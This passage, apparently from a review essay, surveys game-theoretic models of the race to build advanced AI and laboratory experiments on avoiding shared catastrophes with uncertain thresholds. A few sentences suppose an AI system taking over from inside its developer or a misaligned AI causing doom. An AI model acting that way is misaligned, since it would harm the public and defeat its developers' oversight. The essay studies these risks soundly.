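Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two states each decide when to deploy AGI. Deploying costs *I*. With probability π the AGI works and produces value *V*, of which the state that deployed second gets only a share *S*, probably close to zero. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The payoffs are

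leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the follower. Deployment costs 10 and works with probability 0.8; otherwise it causes a catastrophe that means a loss of 1,000 for each state. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10, a loss of 130, while the follower expects a loss of 200. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the expected losses would be 1,930 and 2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs and drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect".

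In this example, a state prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worth the risk only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With the worse catastrophe, the upper limit rises to 2,512.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a greater danger widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the state would be choosing between a loss of 130 and no loss. Tan justifies the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each state should take its rival's acceleration for granted. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

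The losses also cancel only if both states think they are equally likely to cause the catastrophe. A state that gives its own AGI a 90 per cent chance of working and its rival's 80 per cent has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of *D*, or 100 in the example. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and relates it to the unilateralist's curse, in which, of many independent parties, the one that judges an action most favourably takes it on everyone's behalf. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the states most afraid of disaster may hurry the most. By the same formula, a state that gave its own AGI 80 per cent and its rival's 90 would prefer to come second. But Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as people who have justified taking part in the race on the grounds that they would be more careful than their rivals.

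Tan concludes that a warning shot, a limited disaster that shows the larger danger to be real, would not slow the race by itself, because it would mainly raise estimates of *D*. Changing the part of the payoffs that doesn't cancel would help. A regulator could make whoever deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit, but closing the gap completely would require a deposit of 2*D*, which Tan concedes nobody could post when *D* is the loss from global ruin. The winner could also commit to sharing the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 49 per cent of it, so winning would bring almost no advantage over losing.

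### Why a worse catastrophe might deter everyone

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), describes a similar race but lets both sides refrain. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and that whichever AI comes first has a 20 per cent chance of causing doom. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. The expected payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

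| | Other pauses | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **Build** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

This game is a stag hunt in which pausing corresponds to hunting the stag. Tan's cancellation happens in the right-hand column, where the other side builds. The risk of doom there is 20 per cent whatever the row player does, so building is better by 0.8 however terrible doom would be. In the left-hand column, where the other side pauses, the row player can remove the danger by pausing too, so a worse doom is a stronger reason to pause.

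If the risk were only 5 per cent, building alone would bring an expected gain of 0.5, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one at 10 per cent, where the expected gain from building alone falls to zero. If doom were 99 times as bad as winning is good, this threshold would be 1 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, though greater harm makes pausing alone a worse option.

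Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about governments. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If they think the disadvantages of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, though both may still accelerate. Tan replies that this describes countries that have not yet started racing.

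Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find conditions under which a state should pause even if its rival races. In their model, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each either pause or race towards superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each state by *C*, which can be greater than 1. The winner's AI is perfectly safe if the winner paused, but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but the outcome also depends on luck.

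The model produces four "strategic worlds". The figures below come from its formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck matters fairly little (a technological uncertainty of 0.1).

| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Equally capable states, *C* below 1.6 |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect of each other | Equally capable states, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
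| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Equally capable states, *C* above 8.9 |
| **Subversion** | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | The Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both acted alike, *C* between 1.4 and 3.6 |

In the world of Subversion, the Frontrunner will probably win anyway, so it gains little by adding risk, while the Laggard is unlikely to win without gambling. Whether real laggards would gamble may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard in a moderately adversarial contest uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

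Pausing is easier to sustain when losing is less bad. If *W* is 0.7, equally capable states enter the world of Trust when *C* reaches 0.8 and Safe Harmony when it reaches 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty has a similar effect, because sprinting then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

In this model, the severity of the catastrophe affects a state's choice because a state that pauses can still win. If two equally capable states make opposite choices, the one that pauses wins about 18 per cent of the time, and its AI is then safe. Its pause therefore lowers everyone's risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12, and this reduction matters more the worse the catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, but in their payoffs it amounts to building superintelligence with complete care. Even when both states pause, one still wins the full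 prize, so a moratorium under which nobody got superintelligence would be less attractive than pausing is in the model.

The researchers chose the 15 per cent risk by judgement after looking at surveys. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes on that scale. Those respondents were not estimating the risk from a state that races while its rival pauses. In the model, the 15 per cent figure determines both how much speed a state gains by racing and how much danger it creates. If the figure were 5 per cent, equally capable states would need a *C* of 2.9 instead of 1.6 to sustain a joint pause. But a state would pause against a racing rival at a *C* of 5.2 instead of 8.9, because it would gain less speed by racing.

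### Racing and pacing over time

In most of these models, rivals choose once or decide only when to make a single irreversible move. Real companies can speed up, slow down and respond to each other for years. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back under those conditions without a government forcing them to.

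Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its progress so far. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing means keeping the more capable firm's capability at the rising threshold.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A hazard rate of 0.08 a year means that, if no disaster has happened yet, the chance of one in the next year is about 8 per cent. The hazard rate can grow as capability moves further ahead of safety, but the model is easiest to follow if the rate stays constant above the threshold.

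A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. Suppose that this net growth is 0.10 a year, that firms discount future profits at 0.15 a year, and that safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm. Both firms start at the threshold with a profit of 1 a year. If they pace together for ever, their profits grow at half of 0.10 and they face no danger, so each firm's future is worth

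1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

If both race, their profits grow at the full 0.10, but the hazard λ reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate. Each firm's future is then worth

1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ).

The value of racing is 12.5 at a hazard of 0.03, exactly 10 at 0.05, and 7.7 at 0.08. Both firms are therefore better off pacing than racing when the hazard exceeds 0.05. Below 0.05 they can't sustain pacing, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the racing value whatever its rival does.

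The two firms may not pace even when both would earn more by doing so. Whether they do depends on how much a firm loses by holding back alone, and so on α and β separately. Suppose α is 0.20, β is 0.10 and the hazard is 0.08. A firm that paces for two years ends up a year's progress behind where racing would have taken it, but avoids roughly a 15 per cent chance of disaster. The delay costs it about 10 per cent of its later profits if its rival also paces, which makes pacing worthwhile, but about 18 per cent if the rival keeps racing, in which case the firm does better to race.

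Even this overstates what one firm's restraint can achieve. The danger depends on the more capable of the two firms, so a firm can reduce it alone only if it is ahead. If the two are level and one slows down, the other keeps advancing and the danger is the same as before.

The example has three regions:

| Hazard rate | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.05** | Only racing |
| **0.05 to 0.10** | Racing or pacing |
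| **Above 0.10** | Only pacing |

The general formulas for the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which differ only because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit. If the hazard grows with the distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value. Above the upper boundary, a firm in the lead would gain by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows down, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

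In the middle region, two well-informed firms can keep racing until disaster strikes, even though each would prefer that both slowed down. At a hazard of 0.08, they have about a 55 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival will always race, the leader does slightly better by racing on (a value of 0.3448) than by slowing down until the rival catches up (0.3396). If the rival would start pacing after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety.

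The leader can sustain pacing by waiting for its rival to catch up and then advancing alongside it. The firms can also use grim trigger, responding to any breach by racing forever. The threat is believable in the middle region, though carrying it out exposes the punisher to the same disaster.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, mainly because the firms then give up less growth. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall to 0.02 and 0.04, and a hazard of 0.08 would rule out universal racing. A greater hazard also favours pacing, as does patience if the hazard grows over the course of a race.

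If the firms are already above the threshold when they pause, their existing capabilities stay dangerous until safety catches up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.08, waiting is better than racing only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up takes longer, the firms race even under the pacing strategy, so they would do better to agree before their capabilities get far ahead of safety.

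The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### What rivals can see

Those results assume that each firm always knows how capable the other is. But AI companies build and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead even after the rival responds, because neither firm can exceed full speed.

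In the example, pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than about one year at a hazard of 0.055, two years at 0.06, and eight years at 0.08. Above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the benefit of pacing is small. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

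The assumption that hidden models are harmless is questionable. If an AI system could take over from inside the company that built it, a secret race would also be dangerous during the delay, and the other firm would not know to respond.

A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that stop for good instead of slowing down. In its model, only further development is dangerous, so stopping removes the risk at once. If the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, and each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. The leader goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and at most as far as an imaginary firm that keeps wrongly expecting its rival to stop and so overestimates what further progress will earn. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium.

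The paper then considers firms that each suspect their rival will never stop, even though never stopping would be irrational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped has less to lose by letting the rival stop first. But even faster monitoring makes stopping together stable again.

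These results can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. In their model, each team chooses only once, after learning how close the race is. When rivals choose repeatedly, information also lets each reward the other's restraint, which gives both a reason to show restraint.

### Where the models disagree

The main source of disagreement is what a party expects if it alone holds back.

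| Model | What holding back alone achieves | Does a greater catastrophe restrain the parties? |
|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | A safer AI if the team still wins, but a lower chance of winning | The model fixes the value of a disaster |
| **Tan** | Nothing, because the rival deploys with the same risk | No |
| ***The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*** | Nothing if the rival builds | Yes, if each expects the other to pause |
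| **Roussel and colleagues** | Some chance of winning safely | Yes, and a large enough one does so even if the rival races |
| **Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing** | Temporary safety for a leader, none for a firm that is level | Yes, but over a middle range only if the firms expect restraint from each other |

Tan disagrees with the others on a narrower point than the phrase "suicide region" suggests. Throughout that region, both states would be better off if neither deployed, but each deploys because it treats its rival's deployment as certain. If an inspected agreement or a believable threat let a state influence its rival by waiting, the catastrophe would again matter to its decision. Whether states can do this depends on diplomacy and verification, and Tan's model assumes they cannot.

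Another important assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that if a loser's misaligned AI could also bring doom, each side would do best to pause at high enough risk, whatever the other did. Joining the race would then add to the danger from the rival's AI instead of replacing it. Most of these models also have only two players. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more, but joint restraint would probably be harder, as it is in a stag hunt with more players.

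The models take people's beliefs as given, though nobody has measured π, *C* or the hazard rate for advanced AI. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know exactly where the safety threshold lies. In the economist Scott Barrett's threshold model, which researchers have tested in laboratory games, players don't know exactly where the threshold lies.

Governments and companies are also made up of people whose interests can differ. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years and may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win. A commenter on the LessWrong essay writes that individual leaders might see superintelligence as their one chance to avoid dying of old age. They could then value it far more than the public does.

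Even with the right payoffs, a model with two equilibria can't predict which one people will reach. Recent events don't settle which model fits, either. Tan observes that competition between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were raising the alarm, as one would expect if the size of the catastrophe didn't matter. Roussel and colleagues cite the AI safety summits and institutes governments set up from 2023 onwards as signs that fear of losing control had begun to shape policy. Both developments are compatible with either model, because a government can fear a catastrophe and still race if it is sure its rival will.

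## Laboratory games in which one failure costs everyone

Experimenters can find out which equilibrium people reach by having them play for money. In 2008 Milinski and colleagues devised what researchers now call the collective-risk game. Six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to put a total of at least €120 into a common account. In each round, every player contributed €0, €2 or €4. They could see one another's contributions but couldn't talk. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start.

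When that probability was 90 per cent, half the groups reached the target. At 50 per cent only one group in ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016), a review of such experiments, concludes that people must think the risk is high before they will cooperate.

The payoffs explain much of this pattern. A player who contributes a fair share of the target, €20, is certain to keep the other €20 if the group reaches it. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups facing a 10 per cent risk were therefore better off ignoring the target, and groups facing 50 per cent gained nothing on average by reaching it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which has AI language models play this kind of game, also puts the break-even risk at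 one half. Only the groups facing 90 per cent had a clear reason to cooperate, and half of them still failed. The groups that failed came close to €120, which is about the worst total to end on, because the players contributed nearly enough to reach the target and then usually lost the rest of their money.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames these failures mainly on the ban on talking. Later results support him. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described in a review by Hurlstone and colleagues, non-binding pledges raised the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, even though the risk was only 50 per cent. In groups where half the players were richer, pledges raised it from 20 to 60 per cent. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped even culturally mixed groups, though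 it had no effect on genuine free riders.

### What an unknown threshold changes

In Barrett's model, a shared catastrophe might make cooperation easy if everybody knows the threshold at which disaster strikes and the loss would be far greater than the cost of avoiding it. If the countries together do just enough to avoid disaster, any country that withholds its share brings the disaster on itself as well as on the others. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A treaty then only has to set each country's share. But if nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, a country that does slightly less raises the probability of disaster only slightly, and it keeps all the money it saves.

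In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each player also had €20 that they could lose but not spend. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15.

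The players first proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but they weren't binding. Then each player decided, once, how many chips to contribute.

In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. A fair share was 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, at a cost of €6. If everyone contributes a fair share, each player finishes with €32.50. A player who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute their shares saves €6, but loses €0.75 in returns from chips and €15 in the catastrophe, and finishes with €22.75. Each player therefore does better by contributing as long as the others do. But if nobody else contributes, one player's twenty chips can't reach 150, so it is best to give nothing, and everyone finishes with €16. This is a coordination game, like the stag hunt.

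In another version, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, all equally likely, so each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1. It returns €0.05 to its buyer and lowers the buyer's expected loss from catastrophe by €0.15, a hundredth of €15, for a combined benefit of €0.20. The buyer therefore loses €0.80, while the group of ten receives €2 in total.

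Uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If all ten players contribute everything, they are completely safe and finish with €30 each. But a player who holds back the expensive chips while the other nine give everything can expect €38. If every player holds them back, the group can contribute at most 100 cheap chips, which is too few to reduce the danger. A cheap chip then returns only €0.05 of the €0.10 it costs, so self-interested players contribute nothing and finish with €16 each.

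The two remaining versions made the size of the loss uncertain as well, at anything from €10 to €20. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| **150** | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| **100–200** | €15 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
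| **100–200** | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe 18 times out of 20, while none of the 20 groups that didn't know it succeeded. Sixteen of those 20 contributed too little to have any chance. The other four still faced a probability of catastrophe between 80 and 93 per cent, and each time the computerised wheel chose a threshold above what the group had contributed. Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain, as the model predicts, because the average loss was still €15.

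Both groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one member contributed far less than pledged. Only two of the 200 players did this, but it made two of the twenty groups fail, because a group that aims exactly at the threshold has no margin for even one unreliable member.

When the threshold was unknown, players proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much. Between 75 and 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent contributed at least their pledge when the threshold was known. Players said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute, and that they thought a target below 200 would be more believable. About a third of players facing an unknown threshold contributed nothing, and slightly more gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Those ten chips paid the other players a little but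 didn't bring the groups any closer to safety.

### How precisely people must know the threshold

The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty is too much. If the possible thresholds span a range of *W* chips, an extra expensive chip within that range returns €0.05 + €15/*W* to its buyer. That covers the €1 cost only if

*W* ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8.

The game is therefore a coordination game if the group knows the threshold to within a range of about 16 chips, and a prisoner's dilemma if the range is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested both narrower and wider ranges.

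| Threshold | Groups that made certain of avoiding catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145–155** | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140–160** | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135–165** | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100–200** | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 so exactly that they probably come from the same groups. If so, only the three middle rows are new evidence. Those rows fit the prediction well, since success disappeared when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. But with only ten groups in each version, the experiment can't show exactly where cooperation breaks down.

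In these games, uncertainty about the threshold stayed the same throughout. With a real danger, people might learn more about the threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this kind of early warning would come in time to help. In the experiment, 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's contributions fell short of the threshold, the players lost 90 per cent of what they had left.

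Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest at first knew only that it was between $0 and $240. At the start of round six, some of those groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

| What the group knew | Average total contributed | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$120 from the start** | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| **$0–240 throughout** | $101 | 30% | 42% |
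| **$0–240, then $84–156** | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| **$0–240, then $108–132** | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The third column compares all the groups against the same figure, and the last column uses the range each group actually faced. The vaguer warning made no clear difference, but the precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also appeared to improve the chance of success, though with ten groups per version, the difference was small enough that it could have been luck.

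Even the groups with the precise warning mostly aimed for about $120, the middle of the new range, which left a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Contributing $22 each instead of $20 would have removed the danger, but only two groups in ten gave enough in total.

The groups that never got a warning failed often because safety was so expensive, not because their members were selfish. To be certain of safety, they would have had to contribute all $240 they owned, leaving nothing to protect. According to Hurlstone and colleagues' model, a group that maximised its members' total expected earnings would contribute about $107 and accept a 56 per cent chance of catastrophe. The groups came close to that amount, contributing $101 on average, far more than the $11 the model predicts for self-interested players.

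Cooperation held up much better here than in the 2012 experiment, even though the range of possible thresholds was wider. One plausible reason is that players could watch one another over ten rounds and respond, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players each decided once.

A warning can also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this with 750 adults aged 18 to 79, whom they recruited online. Participants played in groups of five, and each started with 40 tokens worth £0.50 each. Some groups expected a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through the game that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

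Players responded by contributing much more. But only 28 per cent of groups given the vaguer warning reached 150 tokens, and 36 per cent of those given the more precise one. Groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning did about as well, at 28 per cent. By the time the warning came, players had little room to catch up. A group on course for 100 tokens, with 50 contributed by halfway, could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

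The experiment also showed that knowing the threshold isn't always enough. All the groups with a known threshold of 100 reached it, but only 64 per cent of those with a threshold of 150 did. Reaching 150 takes 30 tokens from each player and leaves each with 10, while reaching 100 leaves each with 20. Players keep 4 if nobody contributes and catastrophe strikes. Fear of a known threshold therefore works best when avoiding catastrophe costs players little, as Barrett's model predicts.

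### Pledges, grades and fines

If people pledge generously and then contribute little, public criticism might shame them into keeping their word. The Paris Agreement on climate change relies partly on this idea, since governments set their own targets and then review one another's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the idea with 195 students in groups of five.

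If these groups contributed 50 chips or fewer, they were certain to suffer a catastrophe that cost each player €20. The probability of catastrophe fell steadily to zero at 100 chips, which was all they had. In that range, each extra expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and returned €2.25 to the group, including €0.45 to the buyer. So the game was again a prisoner's dilemma. In three of the four versions, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

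Grading raised players' targets and pledges, but it noticeably raised contributions only when players knew that the grades would come after all contributions had been made. Contributions then rose by about 19 per cent, which reduced the average probability of catastrophe to 62 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without grading. The rise in contributions fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

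Successful groups, which contributed at least 75 chips, almost never included anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first of the two contribution stages. Groups that contributed too little to have any chance had between one and two such players on average. Besides giving little themselves, these players led others who had been willing to cooperate to cut their own contributions. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". A pledge that countries can break without penalty provides little assurance.

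*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a test of fines for broken pledges on 371 participants in groups of three. Players earned more by producing more, but higher total production raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out the round's earnings. The paper's formulas imply that self-interested players would each produce about 26 units, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. At 19 units each, the risk would be 33 per cent and average earnings about a quarter higher.

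In some versions, players pledged to limit their own production and paid a fine for each unit above their limit. In others, they rated one another, and the player with the best reputation had a tree planted in his or her name. Most players joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but they set their limits so high that none of the pledges, fines or ratings reduced production. Players could avoid a fine by pledging a higher limit. Unlike a one-shot catastrophe, the game lasted 18 rounds and disaster struck players separately, but any agreement that lets the parties choose their own limits would have the same loophole.

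Barrett and Dannenberg therefore favour agreements that make staying out costly, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

### What the players had at stake

All these players risked only small sums and knew they would not be harmed. In the 2012 experiment, the €20 that players couldn't spend was meant to ensure that nobody lost money overall. People might take much greater care if their lives were at stake. They might also find a real danger harder to believe in than the players did, because the players had been given its probability in writing.

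Most of the players were students, but the online experiment suggests that the results are not limited to them, since adults of all ages also reached a known threshold when it was cheap and often missed it when it was expensive. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an uncertain threshold also did harm when the odds were unclear to players.

Whether groups succeed depends heavily on when the loss would come and who would bear it. In an experiment by Jacquet and colleagues, which the 2016 review summarises, players tried to protect €45. The target was reached by 70 per cent of groups when players would receive the money the next day, and by 36 per cent when they had to wait seven weeks. No group reached it when the money would go to planting trees for the benefit of future generations. In another experiment, 88 per cent of groups succeeded when everyone had the same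 wealth and faced the same risk, but only 13 per cent did when the poorer players faced a higher risk than the rich.

These two results are directly relevant to existential catastrophe, because much of what it would destroy belongs to people who aren't born yet. The more encouraging figures are the better guide to a danger that people expect within a few years and that would kill rich and poor alike.

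Each player also made their own decisions, whereas governments must deal with domestic groups that would lose from an agreement. The political scientist Jessica Green told Inside Climate News that the influence of fossil fuel companies over politics, which these games leave out, is the "first order problem" in climate policy.

### An unknown danger point in AI

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) includes the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI among the situations that these games represent. The closest resemblance is that nobody knows how capable AI systems must be before they could take over, so developers have no agreed limit to stay below. A developer that goes slightly further than planned gets all the commercial benefit and adds only a little to a risk that everyone shares, much like a player who keeps back one expensive chip.

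Players who didn't know the threshold agreed on targets but then fell far short of them, because missing a target by a few chips had no definite consequence. AI developers could also agree on a limit without knowing the threshold, but that limit would probably need a penalty to be as effective as a known threshold.

A larger loss could change this conclusion. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the catastrophe cost each player €15 and complete safety cost up to €11, so players had only a modest incentive to avoid it. By the formula for the dividing line, a loss of more than €95 would have turned even the version with thresholds from 100 to 200 into a coordination game. Extinction would surely be worse for most people than any delay in AI, so an uncertain danger point need not put developers in a prisoner's dilemma. They would still have to trust one another, because it would remain an equilibrium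 for everyone to contribute nothing.

This way out depends on the range having a definite top, where the group is completely safe and can stop. Barrett found that if the probability tails off gradually instead, players have no such point to coordinate on and are usually back in a prisoner's dilemma. He assumes in his model that losses matter in proportion to their size. He notes that under the economist Martin Weitzman's assumptions, which put no limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, every country would want to do all it could whatever the others did. Whether threshold uncertainty prevents cooperation on AI therefore depends partly on how bad the people in charge think the catastrophe would be, which we can't learn from the experiments.

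Other differences make the AI problem harder than the games. Chips add up, so a generous player can compensate for a selfish one, but if the danger comes from the most advanced AI system, one company's restraint can't offset another's haste. Players also all saw the same range, whereas AI companies may disagree about where the danger point is, and a company convinced that its next model falls well short of it expects no benefit from holding the model back. On the other hand, AI companies can watch one another and respond over years, and players did better in games that let them watch and respond than in games with a single decision.

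Tests of AI systems might act as early warnings. In the experiments, however, warnings helped only when they located the threshold to within about 10 per cent of its value, and nobody has a scale for measuring the danger point of AI that precisely. A warning would also have to come while companies could still stop, and Barrett and Dannenberg caution that a tipping point can arrive without warning signs.

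The students in the 2014 experiment also had the advantage of practice, playing five rounds in changing groups before the game that counted. Anna Dreber, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote a commentary on the original 2008 experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed "could learn and get better at reaching the goal" if they played again, which people could not do after an irreversible catastrophe.

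## How people learn from rare disasters and near misses

Most people get neither practice rounds for a real danger nor a written statement of its probability. They mostly judge it by what has happened so far, which usually doesn't include a rare disaster.

Suppose an activity has a 1 per cent chance of ending in disaster each time. The chance of getting through 50 attempts unharmed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so most people who try it 50 times never see a disaster and may conclude that it doesn't happen. The other 39 per cent see at least one, so disasters make up at least 2 per cent of their attempts, and they may think the activity is more dangerous than it is. A person would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

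### Learning the odds by sampling

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how this affects people's choices. They asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others learned by clicking two buttons, each of which drew outcomes from one of the gambles. Clicking was free, and students could continue until they felt confident enough to choose a gamble to play for real money. In each group, 25 students chose between each pair of gambles.

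| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% chance of losing 32** | Certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| **10% chance of winning 32** | Certain gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| **2.5% chance of winning 32** | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first row most resembles a disaster. The gamble was slightly worse on average than the certain loss, yet twice as many students took it when they had learned the odds by sampling. In the other rows, sampling made students less interested in a rare prize. In each case they chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

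One reason is that the students stopped sampling early. The median student clicked the two buttons only 15 times in total, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took that gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. The second half of their draws predicted 75 per cent of their choices, and the first half only 59 per cent. A rare event is less likely than a common one to have happened recently, so this habit would make it count for less even in a long record.

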